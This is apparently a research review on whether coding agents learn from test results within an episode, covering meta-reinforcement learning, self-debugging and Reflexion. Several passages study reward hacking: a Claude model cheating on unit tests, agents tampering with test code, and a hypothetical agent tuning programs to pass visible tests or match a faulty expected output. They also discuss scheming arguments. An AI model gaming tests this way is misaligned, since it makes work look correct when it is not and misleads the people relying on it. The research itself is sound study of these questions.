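# Do language model agents learn from test results and errors within a task?

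## What execution feedback is and what it means to improve within an episode

A language model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files and executing programs it has written. When a program fails, the software returns the result to the model, and the model tries again. Execution feedback is the information returned by running the code, such as test results, compiler errors, crash reports or timings. Later tries often succeed where the first one failed, even though the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds to a given text) stay the same. Researchers disagree about how much of that success comes from the feedback and about what kind of process produces it.

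### An example

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete run on a problem from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks. Given two integers l and r, the program must find the largest remainder when a is divided by b, where l ≤ b ≤ a ≤ r. The problem statement includes a sample input with four cases and their correct answers. The model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that the team had trained for this kind of work. Its first program printed half of r, rounded down, unless l was too large. This was correct in three of the four cases, but for l = 8 and r = 26 the program printed 13 instead of 12. The model then received a message with the sample input, the expected output and the program's output, along with a request for another try.

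The second program dropped the shortcut and tried every b from l to r, keeping the largest remainder. The logic was sound, but the fourth case (l = 1, r = 999,999,999) requires about a billion steps, which would have taken about two minutes. This time the model received only a message that execution took too long. The third program used a corrected version of the shortcut. It set b to one more than half of r and printed the actual remainder, so that 26 divided by 14 leaves 12. This version passed the sample test and then a larger set of tests whose results the model had never received.

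The whole run, from the problem statement to the final submission, is an episode, and each of the three programs is an attempt. The sample test is a visible test, because the model receives its results as it works. Hidden tests decide the final score. (Gehring and colleagues call the two sets "public" and "private".) Without hidden tests, a model that has read "expected 12" could pass by writing a program that prints 12 whenever it reads 8 and 26. A visible pass is fairly weak evidence of a correct program. CodeContests problems in the validation and test sets have between one and seven visible tests, with a median of one.

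The software around the model is called the scaffold. Here it ran the programs, compared the outputs, composed the messages and ended the episode after a visible pass or a third attempt. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this layer the "harness" and includes in it the tools, the isolated environment where code runs, memory, permissions and the channels that return results. An agent working on a whole software repository may issue dozens of commands in one episode, without clear divisions between attempts.

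The context window is the text a model can take in at one time. By the third attempt, it held the problem, two failed programs and two messages. The model can use information from an earlier attempt only if it is in the context window, so notes saved to a file have no effect until the model reads them back. The scaffold controls what stays in the window. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips, and found that its written reasoning would expand the context to between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens (word fragments) within a few turns. Their scaffold therefore discards the earlier reasoning and keeps the programs, the results and a short summary of each change.

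### Kinds of feedback

The scaffold in the example could have reported the first failure in other ways. For the program that printed 13, the options look like this:

| Feedback | Content for the first program |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Failed |
| Count | Three of four cases correct |
| Output comparison | For 8 and 26: expected 12, got 13 |
| Error with a location | None, since the program did not crash |
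| Full trace | r = 26; half of r plus one = 14; 14 is at least 8, so the first branch ran; printed 13 |

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, state the ordering in terms of information theory. Suppose that a program has one faulty line, L, and the model does not know which. Thirty-two equally likely lines amount to five bits of uncertainty, because five well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to single one out. For a given program and test, the location of the fault determines the trace τ, the trace determines the output y, and the output determines the verdict b. Information can only drop out along that chain, so

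$$I(L;b) \leq I(L;y) \leq I(L;\tau)$$

where I is the average number of bits by which the feedback reduces the uncertainty about L. A verdict has two possible values and so carries at most one bit. Usually it carries far less. If 1,000 edits are equally likely to be the right one, finding it takes about 10 bits, and trying a single edit yields about 0.011 bits on average, since the answer is nearly always "failed". A model that works from verdicts alone must therefore take most of its guidance from what it already knows about code. Some experiments give it nothing else: the "minimal feedback" of Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeedbackEval*, is a fixed sentence to the effect that the code is wrong and needs fixing.

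A count or a measurement can show how well an attempt did. The number of tests passed out of ten can carry up to about 3.5 bits, and it allows a comparison between two attempts that both failed. Speed can also be used to grade attempts. In *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026), the scaffold returns compiler errors when a kernel does not compile and the measured speedup when it passes its tests. A speedup of 0.8 shows that the kernel is slower than the reference program, but it does not show which line is slow.

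A crash report shows where the program failed. For example, one in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) identifies a division by zero, the line where it happened (73) and the input that triggered it. Crashes tend to occur close to the fault, because the faulty line attempts something the language doesn't allow. A wrong answer breaks no such rule, so the program keeps running with the bad value until the test compares its output with the expected output. The failed assertion (the check inside the test) is therefore the same line wherever the fault lies. This probably explains why the small models that McAndrews (2026) tested in *Feedback Over Form* could repair many undefined names and syntax errors but few wrong answers.

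A full trace records the program's run step by step. The tracer in *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (2025) logs each variable change, call, returned value and exception. Without such a record, the model has to simulate the program itself. Adnan and Kuhn point out that a model that gets each step right 98% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting through 50 steps without a mistake. Some "traces" in the literature are such simulations. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the model wrote the trace, so it contained no new facts about the run. A reflection, which is a note the model writes about why an attempt failed, may well help, but any new evidence in it comes from the feedback that preceded it.

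More information does not guarantee a better repair. The inequality limits what anyone could extract from the feedback, and a particular model may extract much less, for instance when the one value that matters is hard to find in a long trace. In some settings the model hardly needs the details. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) planted bugs in Java programs and found that simply reporting a failure helped about as much as giving test results or compiler errors.

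Still, a score shows only how good an attempt was, while a message also gives evidence about what to change. The model must interpret that evidence. "Expected 12, got 13" contains no instruction, and it takes some arithmetic to see that the shortcut overshoots by one when r is even. A programmer who reads such a message and fixes the formula is debugging, which requires no notion of reward.

### Learning in the weights and change within the context

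Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights based on scores. In its outcome-based form, the model tries a problem several times, a grader gives each finished try one score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text of high-scoring tries more probable and the text of low-scoring tries less probable. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each score with the average for the group of tries. In the simple version that Hübotter and colleagues use, try $i$ with score $r_i$ receives the "advantage"

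$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$$

If one of four tries passes and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the passing try receives an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others −0.25. Every token in a try receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a faulty line or a correct one. If all four tries fail, every advantage is zero and the algorithm learns nothing from that problem.

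Gehring and colleagues applied a related algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), to whole episodes. An episode earned 1 if the final program passed all the tests, visible and hidden, and −1 if it failed any, with a small penalty for responses that contained no valid code. The model could read test messages in its context window, such as the message that 8 and 26 should give 12, but the reward went only to the training algorithm. The messages affected the weights only indirectly. If good use of a message led to a pass, the update made that use more probable, but it also favoured better first programs and more varied guesses, since these raise the final score too.

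Within an episode, the model's weights stay fixed. Its third program differs from its first because different text precedes it and because the model samples its words partly at random. If the scaffold clears the context and poses the problem again, the model retains nothing from its earlier attempts. In-context improvement means that later attempts are better because of what the context contains. Weight updates last and also affect other tasks, but they require a lot of experience. Gehring and colleagues ran 8,000 updates on their 70-billion-parameter model, each from a batch of 256 sequences.

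### Revision against a fresh start

The example episode ended in success, but that alone does not show that the messages helped. The model may have succeeded only because it had three tries. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time from scratch will solve it at least once in three independent tries about 66% of the time. So the success rate would rise with the number of attempts even if the model ignored its feedback.

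The usual measure of success over repeated tries is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n programs for each problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the number c that pass:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

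The fraction is the chance that k programs picked from the n are all wrong, and the average is over problems. With ten programs, two of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Repeated sampling can greatly increase the share of problems solved. One of the paper's models solved 37.7% of 164 short problems with one program per problem, and 77.5% with 100.

Pass@k does not suit agents well, for two reasons. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the estimate assumes independent samples, but the model writes each revision after seeing its earlier attempts. Pass@k also counts a success if any of the k programs is correct, while an agent usually has to choose one program to submit without knowing the hidden tests.

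The 1@3 solve rate fits the agent's situation better. In an n@k solve rate, the model produces k programs, n of them are submitted, and the problem counts as solved if any submission passes the hidden tests. Under 1@3, which allows one submission, revision gets one episode of up to three attempts, while fresh sampling gets three independent programs and can use the visible tests to help choose among them. Both methods have the same budget of three outputs.

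Without that control, a repair loop can look much more useful than it is. Adnan and Kuhn collected tasks that a loop had failed to solve after six calls. Six fresh samples, with no feedback, solved 22.4% of those from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python tasks. A loop that keeps revising a poor first program gives up the chance to succeed by starting over.

The budget must be measured in some unit, such as outputs or tokens. Counting outputs somewhat favours revision, because a revision prompt includes the earlier programs and messages and so uses more tokens than a fresh prompt. On the other hand, an episode that passes the visible tests early leaves part of its budget unused. Adnan and Kuhn point out that if richer feedback makes each call ρ times as long, it must reduce the number of calls by at least 1 − 1/ρ to avoid increasing their total length. For example, feedback that makes calls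 a quarter longer must reduce their number by at least a fifth.

If revision does better at an equal budget, something in the context helped, but not necessarily the feedback message. The failed program alone might steer the model towards a different one. A tie is also ambiguous, because staying too close to a bad first draft can cancel out the benefit of useful feedback.

Several explanations could account for a real gain. The model may produce varied programs, which are then filtered using the visible tests. It may debug in the ordinary way, or imitate the bug fixes in its training data. Or training may have produced something more general, a learned reinforcement-learning procedure that operates inside the context window and uses visible test results in place of a reward the model never receives. Baronio and colleagues say their training method could be seen as a variant of meta-learning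 or in-context reinforcement learning, the fields that study such procedures. The experiments have to establish which of these explanations fits the behaviour of coding agents.

The answer matters for AI safety because some arguments about scheming assume that training agents on a broad range of tasks teaches them a general procedure for pursuing whatever signals success. A scheming model pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own aims. If agents have mostly learned to read error messages and fix code, their progress within an episode is little evidence for that assumption.

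## Theory: when revising from feedback would count as learned reinforcement learning

In 2016 two research groups showed that a neural network can learn from reward while its weights stay fixed. Each group trained a network by reinforcement learning on many related tasks, then froze its weights and gave it new tasks. The network's choices improved as it received rewards. Their work gives "learned reinforcement-learning procedure" a fairly exact meaning, so we can ask whether a coding agent has one.

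### Training a network to learn from reward

Both groups used recurrent neural networks, which read their input one step at a time and carry a set of internal numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their simplest tasks were bandit problems, in which a player chooses among several levers, or "arms", and each arm pays out with its own unknown probability. The player has to divide a limited number of pulls between finding out which arm is best (exploration) and pulling the best arm found so far (exploitation).

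Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, describe each task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. Training draws a task M from a distribution ρ, and the agent plays several episodes on it, a series that Duan and colleagues call a trial. At every step the network receives the new state, its last action, the reward for that action and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over between episodes on the same task and starts afresh with each new task. The outer loop adjusts the weights θ to maximize the reward collected over the whole trial:

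$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{trial}}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here r is the reward at step t, γ is a number no larger than 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less, and π is the policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, make the action depend on the entire history with the current task:

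$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_t = (h_{t-1},\ a_{t-1},\ r_{t-1},\ x_t)$$

where x stands for what the agent observes and h for the history, which grows by one action, one reward and one observation at every step. The weights in this formula don't change during a task, but the history does, and so the behaviour can. That change is the inner loop. Nobody programs it. It arises because a policy that ignored its rewards would have to play every bandit the same way and would earn little on average. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, adding up the reward over several episodes also makes exploration worthwhile, since an agent that works out the task early collects more later on.

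After training, Duan and colleagues' network earned 83.5 on average from 100 pulls of a ten-armed bandit. Random play earned 49.9, and the Gittins index, a method that mathematicians designed for bandits, earned 82.8. The network fell behind the Gittins index on harder versions (438.9 against 463.7 with 50 arms and 500 pulls). In small mazes with a target in an unknown location, the network's successful runs took about 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. They got no shorter in episodes three to five, and the agent occasionally searched again for a target it had already found.

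Two of Wang and colleagues' experiments bear closely on coding agents. In one, they removed the reward from the network's input and changed nothing else. The training algorithm still used the reward to adjust the weights, but the agent performed at chance level. An inner loop can't work on these tasks if only the training algorithm receives the reward, because nothing else in the network's input shows which arm is good.

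The other experiment used eleven arms and five pulls. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, a target arm gave 5, and an informative arm gave between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount indicating which arm was the target. Pulling the informative arm first yields 0.55 on average, less than the 1.4 expected from pulling one of the other arms at random. But the remaining four pulls can then yield 5 each, for a total of about 20.5. An agent that tries the other arms until it finds the target, then stays on it, averages 11. The trained network pulled the informative arm first and the target from then on.

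Learned procedures of this kind can be fast. In a task adapted from experiments on monkeys, the agent chose between two unfamiliar images, one of which always brought a reward. The trained agent picked the rewarded image every time from its second choice onwards. So a coding agent that fixes its program after a single error message could still be running a learned reinforcement-learning procedure.

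The term "in-context reinforcement learning" has since become rather loose. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply it in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* to agents that solve new tasks without parameter updates by conditioning on context such as their past actions and observations. The Llama model that found the largest remainder on its third try would qualify under this definition. The dispute about coding agents is over whether they use the record of attempts and rewards in the context to shift towards whatever earned more reward, which is a narrower sense of the term.

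### The same structure in a coding agent

The training that Gehring and colleagues gave their Llama model matches the 2016 scheme in most respects:

| Part of the scheme | Recurrent agents | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task distribution | Bandits, mazes | Programming problems |
| Unknown within a task | Payout odds, place of the target | A program that passes the hidden tests |
| Action | A pull or a step | A program |
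| Memory | Hidden state | Context window |
| History | Observations, actions, rewards | Problem statement, programs, test messages |
| Outer loop | Training on the reward of the whole trial | Training on the score of the final program |
| Inner loop | Later choices depend on earlier results | Later programs depend on earlier results |
| Reward in the input | Yes | No |

A single coding episode with many test runs contains everything the scheme requires. The problem stays fixed, each run gives evidence about the same unknown, the context carries that evidence forward, and the final score depends on how well the later programs use it. LaMer and ORBIT train language models across several complete episodes on the same problem, but the scheme doesn't require this. A test run corresponds to one pull of a bandit, and Wang and colleagues use "episode" for a whole series of 100 pulls on one bandit.

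The main difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that the recurrent agents received their past rewards as input, while the coding agent never receives its own. The experiment that withheld the reward suggests that the coding agent can adapt only if something else in its context carries information about the reward. Visible test results do, because programs that pass the visible tests are more likely to pass the hidden ones. A result that carries this information is a surrogate reward. Training could produce an inner loop that uses the surrogate reward, as it did with bandit payouts, because policies that use it score higher.

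Another difference is that every pull in a bandit counts towards the total, so an exploratory pull gives up some expected reward. Gehring and colleagues scored only the final program, so a failed first attempt only used up one of the model's three tries. In principle, such training favours exploration more than a bandit does, but their scaffold ended the episode at the first visible pass, so the model could not probe a program that had passed but might still be wrong.

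The starting points are also very different. Duan and colleagues began with random weights, so any adaptation their agents showed must have come from the outer loop. A language model begins reinforcement learning after training on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about fixing code. If it adapts within an episode, it may have been able to do so before reinforcement learning began.

### Four explanations of a better final program

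The simplest explanation is filtering. The model writes one program after another, the visible tests reject most of the bad ones, and one that passes becomes the submission. Later programs need not be better than earlier ones. The scaffold can do the filtering without the model, by ending the episode as soon as a program passes.

In ordinary debugging, the model reads the message as information about the program and corrects what the message shows to be wrong, as in the remainder example.

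Imitation is a third possibility. A context that holds a program, an error and a second program looks like the record of somebody fixing a bug. Most such records end in success, so a model trained to continue text will tend to write a corrected version next. It may also copy the parts of earlier attempts that seemed to work. The next program could therefore improve even if the model made little use of the particular error message.

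Finally, the model may have learned a procedure that raises a surrogate reward. The model would compare the results of its attempts, keep the features that accompanied higher values, and try variations when the values stopped rising. This procedure would work on a count of passed tests, a speed measurement or any other number that had tracked the reward in training.

These explanations overlap, and debugging and learned reinforcement learning are the hardest to separate. Solving a bandit problem optimally requires inference, which means keeping a probability for each way the arms might be set, updating it after each pull and acting on the result. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a trained network approximates this optimal policy if it is expressive enough and its training finds the global optimum. Experiments in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement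 Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) suggest that the hidden state acts as a "belief state", a running summary of what the evidence so far implies about the task. A programmer who narrows down a fault from error messages is doing something similar. Since every kind of learned procedure can use feedback as evidence, debugging has to be distinguished by its goal, which is a program that does what the problem asks, whereas the surrogate-raising procedure aims at better visible results. The two lead to the same edits as long as the tests are right.

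Filtering also overlaps with the learned procedure, because "stop when the tests pass" is a very crude rule for responding to a score.

### A worked example

An example shows how much filtering alone can achieve. Suppose each program is correct with probability 0.3, correct programs always pass the visible tests, and wrong ones pass with probability 0.2. The agent has at most three attempts and stops at the first program that passes the visible tests.

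One attempt passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 and fails with probability 0.56. If the agent ignores all feedback and writes a fresh program after each failure, its final program is correct with probability

$$0.3 \times (1 + 0.56 + 0.56^2) \approx 0.56$$

Final correctness has risen from 30% to 56% even though nothing has been learned and the third program is no better on average than the first. Among the programs that pass, the share of correct ones is

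$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{visible pass}) = \frac{0.3}{0.44} \approx 0.68$$

This share, 68%, is also the highest success rate that blind resampling can reach, however many attempts the agent gets, because about a third of the passes are false and each false pass ends the episode.

Now suppose that the agent reads the feedback and that this raises the chance of a correct program to 0.5 on the second and third attempts. A later attempt then fails the visible tests with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the final figure becomes

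$$0.3 + 0.56 \times 0.5 + 0.56 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \approx 0.69$$

The total gain over a single attempt is 39 percentage points, of which 26 come from filtering and 13 come from reading the feedback. A study that reported only the rise from 30% to 69% would overstate the contribution of feedback by a factor of three.

A different change would make the agent look better but perform worse. Suppose after a failure it adjusts its programs to the visible tests without understanding the problem any better. Later programs are still correct with probability 0.3, but wrong ones now pass the visible tests with probability 0.6.

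| Behaviour after a visible failure | Episode ends in a visible pass | Final program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 44% | 30% |
| Blind resampling | 82% | 56% |
| Feedback makes later programs more often correct | 91% | 69% |
| Feedback makes wrong programs pass more often | 96% | 52% |

The agent in the bottom row passes the visible tests most often but scores lower on correctness than blind resampling. An evaluation based on visible tests alone would rank it first.

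Real problems also vary in difficulty, which can hide a benefit from feedback. Suppose the 30% average comes from an even mix of problems that the agent solves 60% of the time and problems that it never solves. Most of the problems left after the first attempt are then impossible ones, and a second attempt without feedback succeeds only about 17% of the time. An agent that still succeeds on 30% of its second attempts is therefore benefiting from the feedback, even though its success rate has not changed. The right comparison is between its second attempts and fresh samples on the same leftover problems.

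None of these figures can separate debugging from imitation or from a surrogate-raising procedure. All three could raise the later attempts to 0.5.

### Learning to learn by imitation

Imitation and learned reinforcement learning may not even be separate explanations. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran conventional reinforcement-learning algorithms on many separate tasks and saved the record of each run, from its clumsy beginning to its competent end. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the learner's next action from a stretch of the record that could span several episodes. The training minimized

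$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

where n numbers the tasks, o is the current observation and h is the history of observations, actions and rewards before it. This is plain imitation. But the learner in the records keeps getting better, so an accurate prediction calls for actions slightly better than those in the context. If the transformer then acts for itself and reads its own history, it should go on improving with its weights fixed.

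The transformer did improve over successive episodes. In one environment, Dark Room, the agent knows its own position and has 20 steps per episode to find which square of a nine-by-nine grid brings a reward. In another, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which allows 6,561 combinations. Training covered fewer than 2,000 of these, and the transformer still came close to optimal play on combinations that were mostly new to it. A second transformer, which Laskin and colleagues trained only on expert runs, mostly failed to explore or improve. The first transformer began to improve when its context covered about one episode, and needed two to four episodes of context for near-optimal learning. Lee, Xie and colleagues, in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar result by training a transformer to predict optimal actions.

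This is solid evidence that a transformer can learn, from prediction alone, behaviour that improves with reward. It doesn't establish whether language models have learned such behaviour from ordinary text. Code histories and programming forums contain many records of people improving a program step by step, and these might play the same role as the learning histories.

In *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper*, Sam Marks argues that the transformer may not have learned a general algorithm, because the tasks were too alike and too simple to require one. The 81 tasks in Dark Room differ only in which square is rewarded, so an agent can solve them by wandering until it finds the reward and then going back to that square in later episodes. Marks attributes the failure of the transformer trained on experts to its training data. Every episode ended in reward, so the transformer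 had no occasion to learn to behave differently when there was no reward. He would have counted it as strong evidence of a fairly general algorithm if an agent trained on Dark Room had then learned a task with keys and boxes.

In reply, one reader agreed that the tasks were narrow but thought some distillation of the algorithm might still be happening, and expected later work to use a wider range of tasks. Another found the result unsurprising either way, since a good predictor of agents should be able to simulate a rough learning algorithm, among other things. A third pointed to the water maze, where the agent sees only images and the target can be anywhere. Marks answered that the agent could succeed there too by returning to the last place it was rewarded. He added that learning inside a context window can draw only on the last few episodes, and predicted that it would contribute only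 a "rounding error" to AI capabilities compared with ordinary training.

That prediction rested partly on short context windows, and it is weaker now that agents can fit dozens of test runs into one window. The objection about narrow tasks holds up better. The bandit experiment is perhaps the strongest evidence against it. Rewards were mostly under odd-numbered arms in training and mostly under even-numbered arms in testing, yet the transformer did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated, so it had clearly not just memorized which arms tend to give rewards. Still, a rule of returning to the arm that has given rewards would account for much of this result too.

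A rule like that is itself a response to reward, so the disagreement is about how general the response is. The same applies to coding agents. An agent might have the habit "if the output is off by one, check the boundary of the loop", and a few thousand such habits could produce impressive gains within an episode without any general procedure for raising a score.

### Training by reward and wanting reward

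Even if training did give a model a general procedure of this kind, that would not by itself show that the model wants reward or has any representation of it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that drawing this conclusion is usually a mistake. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward, and he doubts that reinforcement learning generally produces such agents.

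His argument starts from what reward does mechanically. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to act the same way in similar situations, and so strengthens the processes that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and grasping it. If the robot was not thinking about the button at the time, the press strengthened no thoughts about it. Similarly, a reward for passing the hidden tests strengthens steps like working an example by hand or rereading the problem, and a model could become very good at these without representing the grader.

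Turner argues that training that selects for high reward does not necessarily produce agents that pursue reward. If selection always made its criterion the agent's goal, humans would have genetic fitness as their goal, because evolution selected for it, and they do not. Selection for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things.

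Critics answer that the score never matches success at the task perfectly. Hidden tests miss some errors and reject some good programs. Wherever the score and the task differ, a model that does what it expects will be rewarded will outscore one that tries to do the task. If the model understands its situation well, training should then gradually favour the reward-directed policy. This holds only if the model tries such a policy at least occasionally, since training can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs, but the policy can be rare at first.

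*Physics of RL* (2026) studies this trade-off in a toy mathematical model. Reasoning about reward is useful in every environment, whereas a habit that suits one environment is useful only there. In the toy model, reasoning about reward can therefore start out rarer and still come to dominate if training is diverse enough. A commenter on the post adds the condition that what a model learns about pursuing reward in one environment has to carry over to the others. In Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model*, training favours any pattern of thought that causes the behaviour that gets that pattern selected. Both reward-seeking and a plain interest in working code can meet that description.

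Turner's essay concerns a class of algorithms that includes PPO, which Gehring and colleagues used, and he acknowledges limits that matter for coding agents. He allows that a broad curriculum might strengthen thinking about reward, because such thinking would help in every task, and he had not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. Coding agents start from such models, and many train on a broad mix of tasks. His argument establishes that training on reward doesn't necessarily produce reward-seeking, but it gives much less reason to think reward-seeking unlikely in these agents. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, later made the same clarification and cited a Claude model's cheating on unit tests as a case of reward-seeking behaviour.

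Turner would describe that case differently. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he maintains that his essay was never about models gaming a specification. A reader commenting on the follow-up takes a middle position, that recent models seem to want to "solve the task", where "task" means something closer to the reward than to what people intended and can include tampering with the test code. Such a model wouldn't necessarily seize control of its reward if it could, but it would behave much like an agent with a surrogate reward. Direct measurements of reward-seeking have to distinguish between these possibilities.

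Learning within an episode and seeking reward can also occur separately. A model might predict what the grader checks and write its first program to pass those checks, before any feedback arrives. Another might improve steadily from passing three tests to passing nine through habits acquired in training, without any beliefs about a grader.

### Six criteria

No single observation would establish that a coding agent runs a learned reinforcement-learning procedure on a surrogate reward, but each of the following six would rule out some of the simpler explanations.

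1. The behaviour depends on the content of the signal. Wang and colleagues' agents fell to chance without the reward input. For a coding agent, the equivalent test is to withhold the feedback, scramble it or swap it for feedback from another program. If later attempts improve just as much, filtering or imitation is enough to explain them. Debugging passes this test as easily as a learned procedure does.

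2. The behaviour moves towards higher values. If one attempt scores three tests out of ten and another seven, the next should build on the one that scored seven. A sensible debugger would do so too, because the better program is probably closer to correct. The evidence is therefore stronger when the score is the only guide, for instance when the experimenter assigns it arbitrarily.

3. The agent explores for information. The model for this is the eleven-armed bandit, where the network gave up some immediate reward to find the target. A coding agent might spend one of its few attempts on a program that it expects to fail, because the failure will show which of two ideas is wrong. Adding a print statement counts for less, as it costs almost nothing and human programmers do it constantly.

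4. The behaviour carries over to new tasks and new signals. A model that learned to raise the number of passed tests should also manage to raise an unfamiliar score. This is the demand that Marks made of the Dark Room agent. It should not be absolute, since even the agents of 2016 met it only in part. When Wang and colleagues trained them on bandits whose two arms had linked odds, they coped with other linked bandits but did worse on bandits with independent arms.

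5. Training strengthens the behaviour. If the outer loop created the procedure, the model should respond to feedback more effectively after reinforcement learning than before it. The comparison has to separate that response from the better first attempts that training also produces. Stronger debugging skill after training would meet this criterion as well.

6. The behaviour follows the signal when the signal and the task conflict. Suppose that a visible test for the remainder problem wrongly expects 13 where the correct answer is 12. A debugger who cares about the problem would keep the correct program and perhaps report the faulty test. A procedure that raises the surrogate would produce 13.

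The conflict test comes closest to separating debugging from the pursuit of a surrogate, but a model may output 13 because it takes the test as the better guide to what the user wants, which is often reasonable in real software work. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a flawed reward during training from cheating on a task set out in the context. The two often go together, but a model that games a visible test in its prompt need not have learned to do so from a flawed training reward. Clear instructions on whether the problem statement or the test takes precedence make an output of 13 much harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

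## Prompting experiments: models asked to repair their own code

The simplest experiments on execution feedback change only the prompt. Researchers show a trained model the result of running its program and ask for a revision. In 2023, the papers introducing two such methods, Self-Debugging and Reflexion, reported large gains, and many imitators followed. Later studies compared revising a program with sampling new ones from scratch, a control both papers mostly lacked, and much of the gain disappeared.

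### Self-Debugging

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, by Chen and colleagues, describes a loop of up to ten turns. The model writes a program and the scaffold runs it. The model then explains the program in plain language, receives a message on whether the program is correct, and revises it. The message comes from unit tests if there are any, and otherwise from the model itself. The prompt begins with a few worked examples of these steps.

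One of those examples is a database question about which customers have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as an order status. The first query finds orders with either status, and explaining it reveals the mismatch with the question. The second looks for a single order with both statuses and returns an empty table, because no such order exists. The third finds the customers for each status separately and keeps those on both lists.

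Chen and colleagues tried the method on database queries, on translating 560 C++ functions into Python (the TransCoder benchmark) and on 500 short Python tasks (MBPP). They gave the model all ten tests for each TransCoder function, but only one of the three tests for each MBPP task. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by GPT-4 and by Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for code.

| Feedback | TransCoder, Codex | TransCoder, GPT-4 | MBPP, Codex | MBPP, GPT-4 |
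|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 80.4 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
| Only that the program is wrong | 89.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| Test results | 91.6 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Test results and explanation | 92.5 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 80.4 |

On MBPP, most of the gain came without any details about the failure. GPT-4 gained 6.0 points when told only that its program was wrong, and 7.8 when given the test results. Even the smaller gain depended on the tests, which were used to select the programs the model had to revise. When Chen and colleagues stopped running the tests and GPT-4 had to judge its own code, it gained at most 3.6 points on MBPP and about one point on TransCoder. Details about the failure helped GPT-4 a lot on TransCoder, where many of the bugs came from small differences between the two languages that show up as soon as the code runs.

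On MBPP, a rough comparison puts debugging one program slightly behind sampling ten. Codex solved 72.2% of the tasks when it wrote ten programs and the scaffold chose one, using the visible test and a majority vote on outputs. When it debugged a single program for up to ten turns, it solved 70.8% at best, though successful debugging usually took three turns or fewer and so needed less computation. Debugging with test results and explanations raised the solve rate by 8.4 points when it started from a single program, but by only 3.4 points when it started from the program chosen from ten. On the database queries, debugging one query did as well as choosing among 16.

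### Reflexion

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) called their method in *Reflexion* "verbal reinforcement learning". The agent attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a language model reads the record of it and writes a reflection. The agent then starts the task over with that reflection in its context. The memory holds at most three reflections.

In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, one agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1 and then looked elsewhere for a lamp, although the lamp was also on desk 1. After failing, it wrote a reflection that recorded where the lamp was. On the next attempt it went straight to desk 1 and succeeded. Over 12 tries the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks, beating an agent that started over without reflections by 22 percentage points. The comparison is fair because both agents got the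 same number of tries. But the lamp's location is a remembered fact, and a note of it would help even an agent that could not learn from reward.

For programming, the model wrote up to six unit tests and revised its program until they passed. GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to bad tests. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

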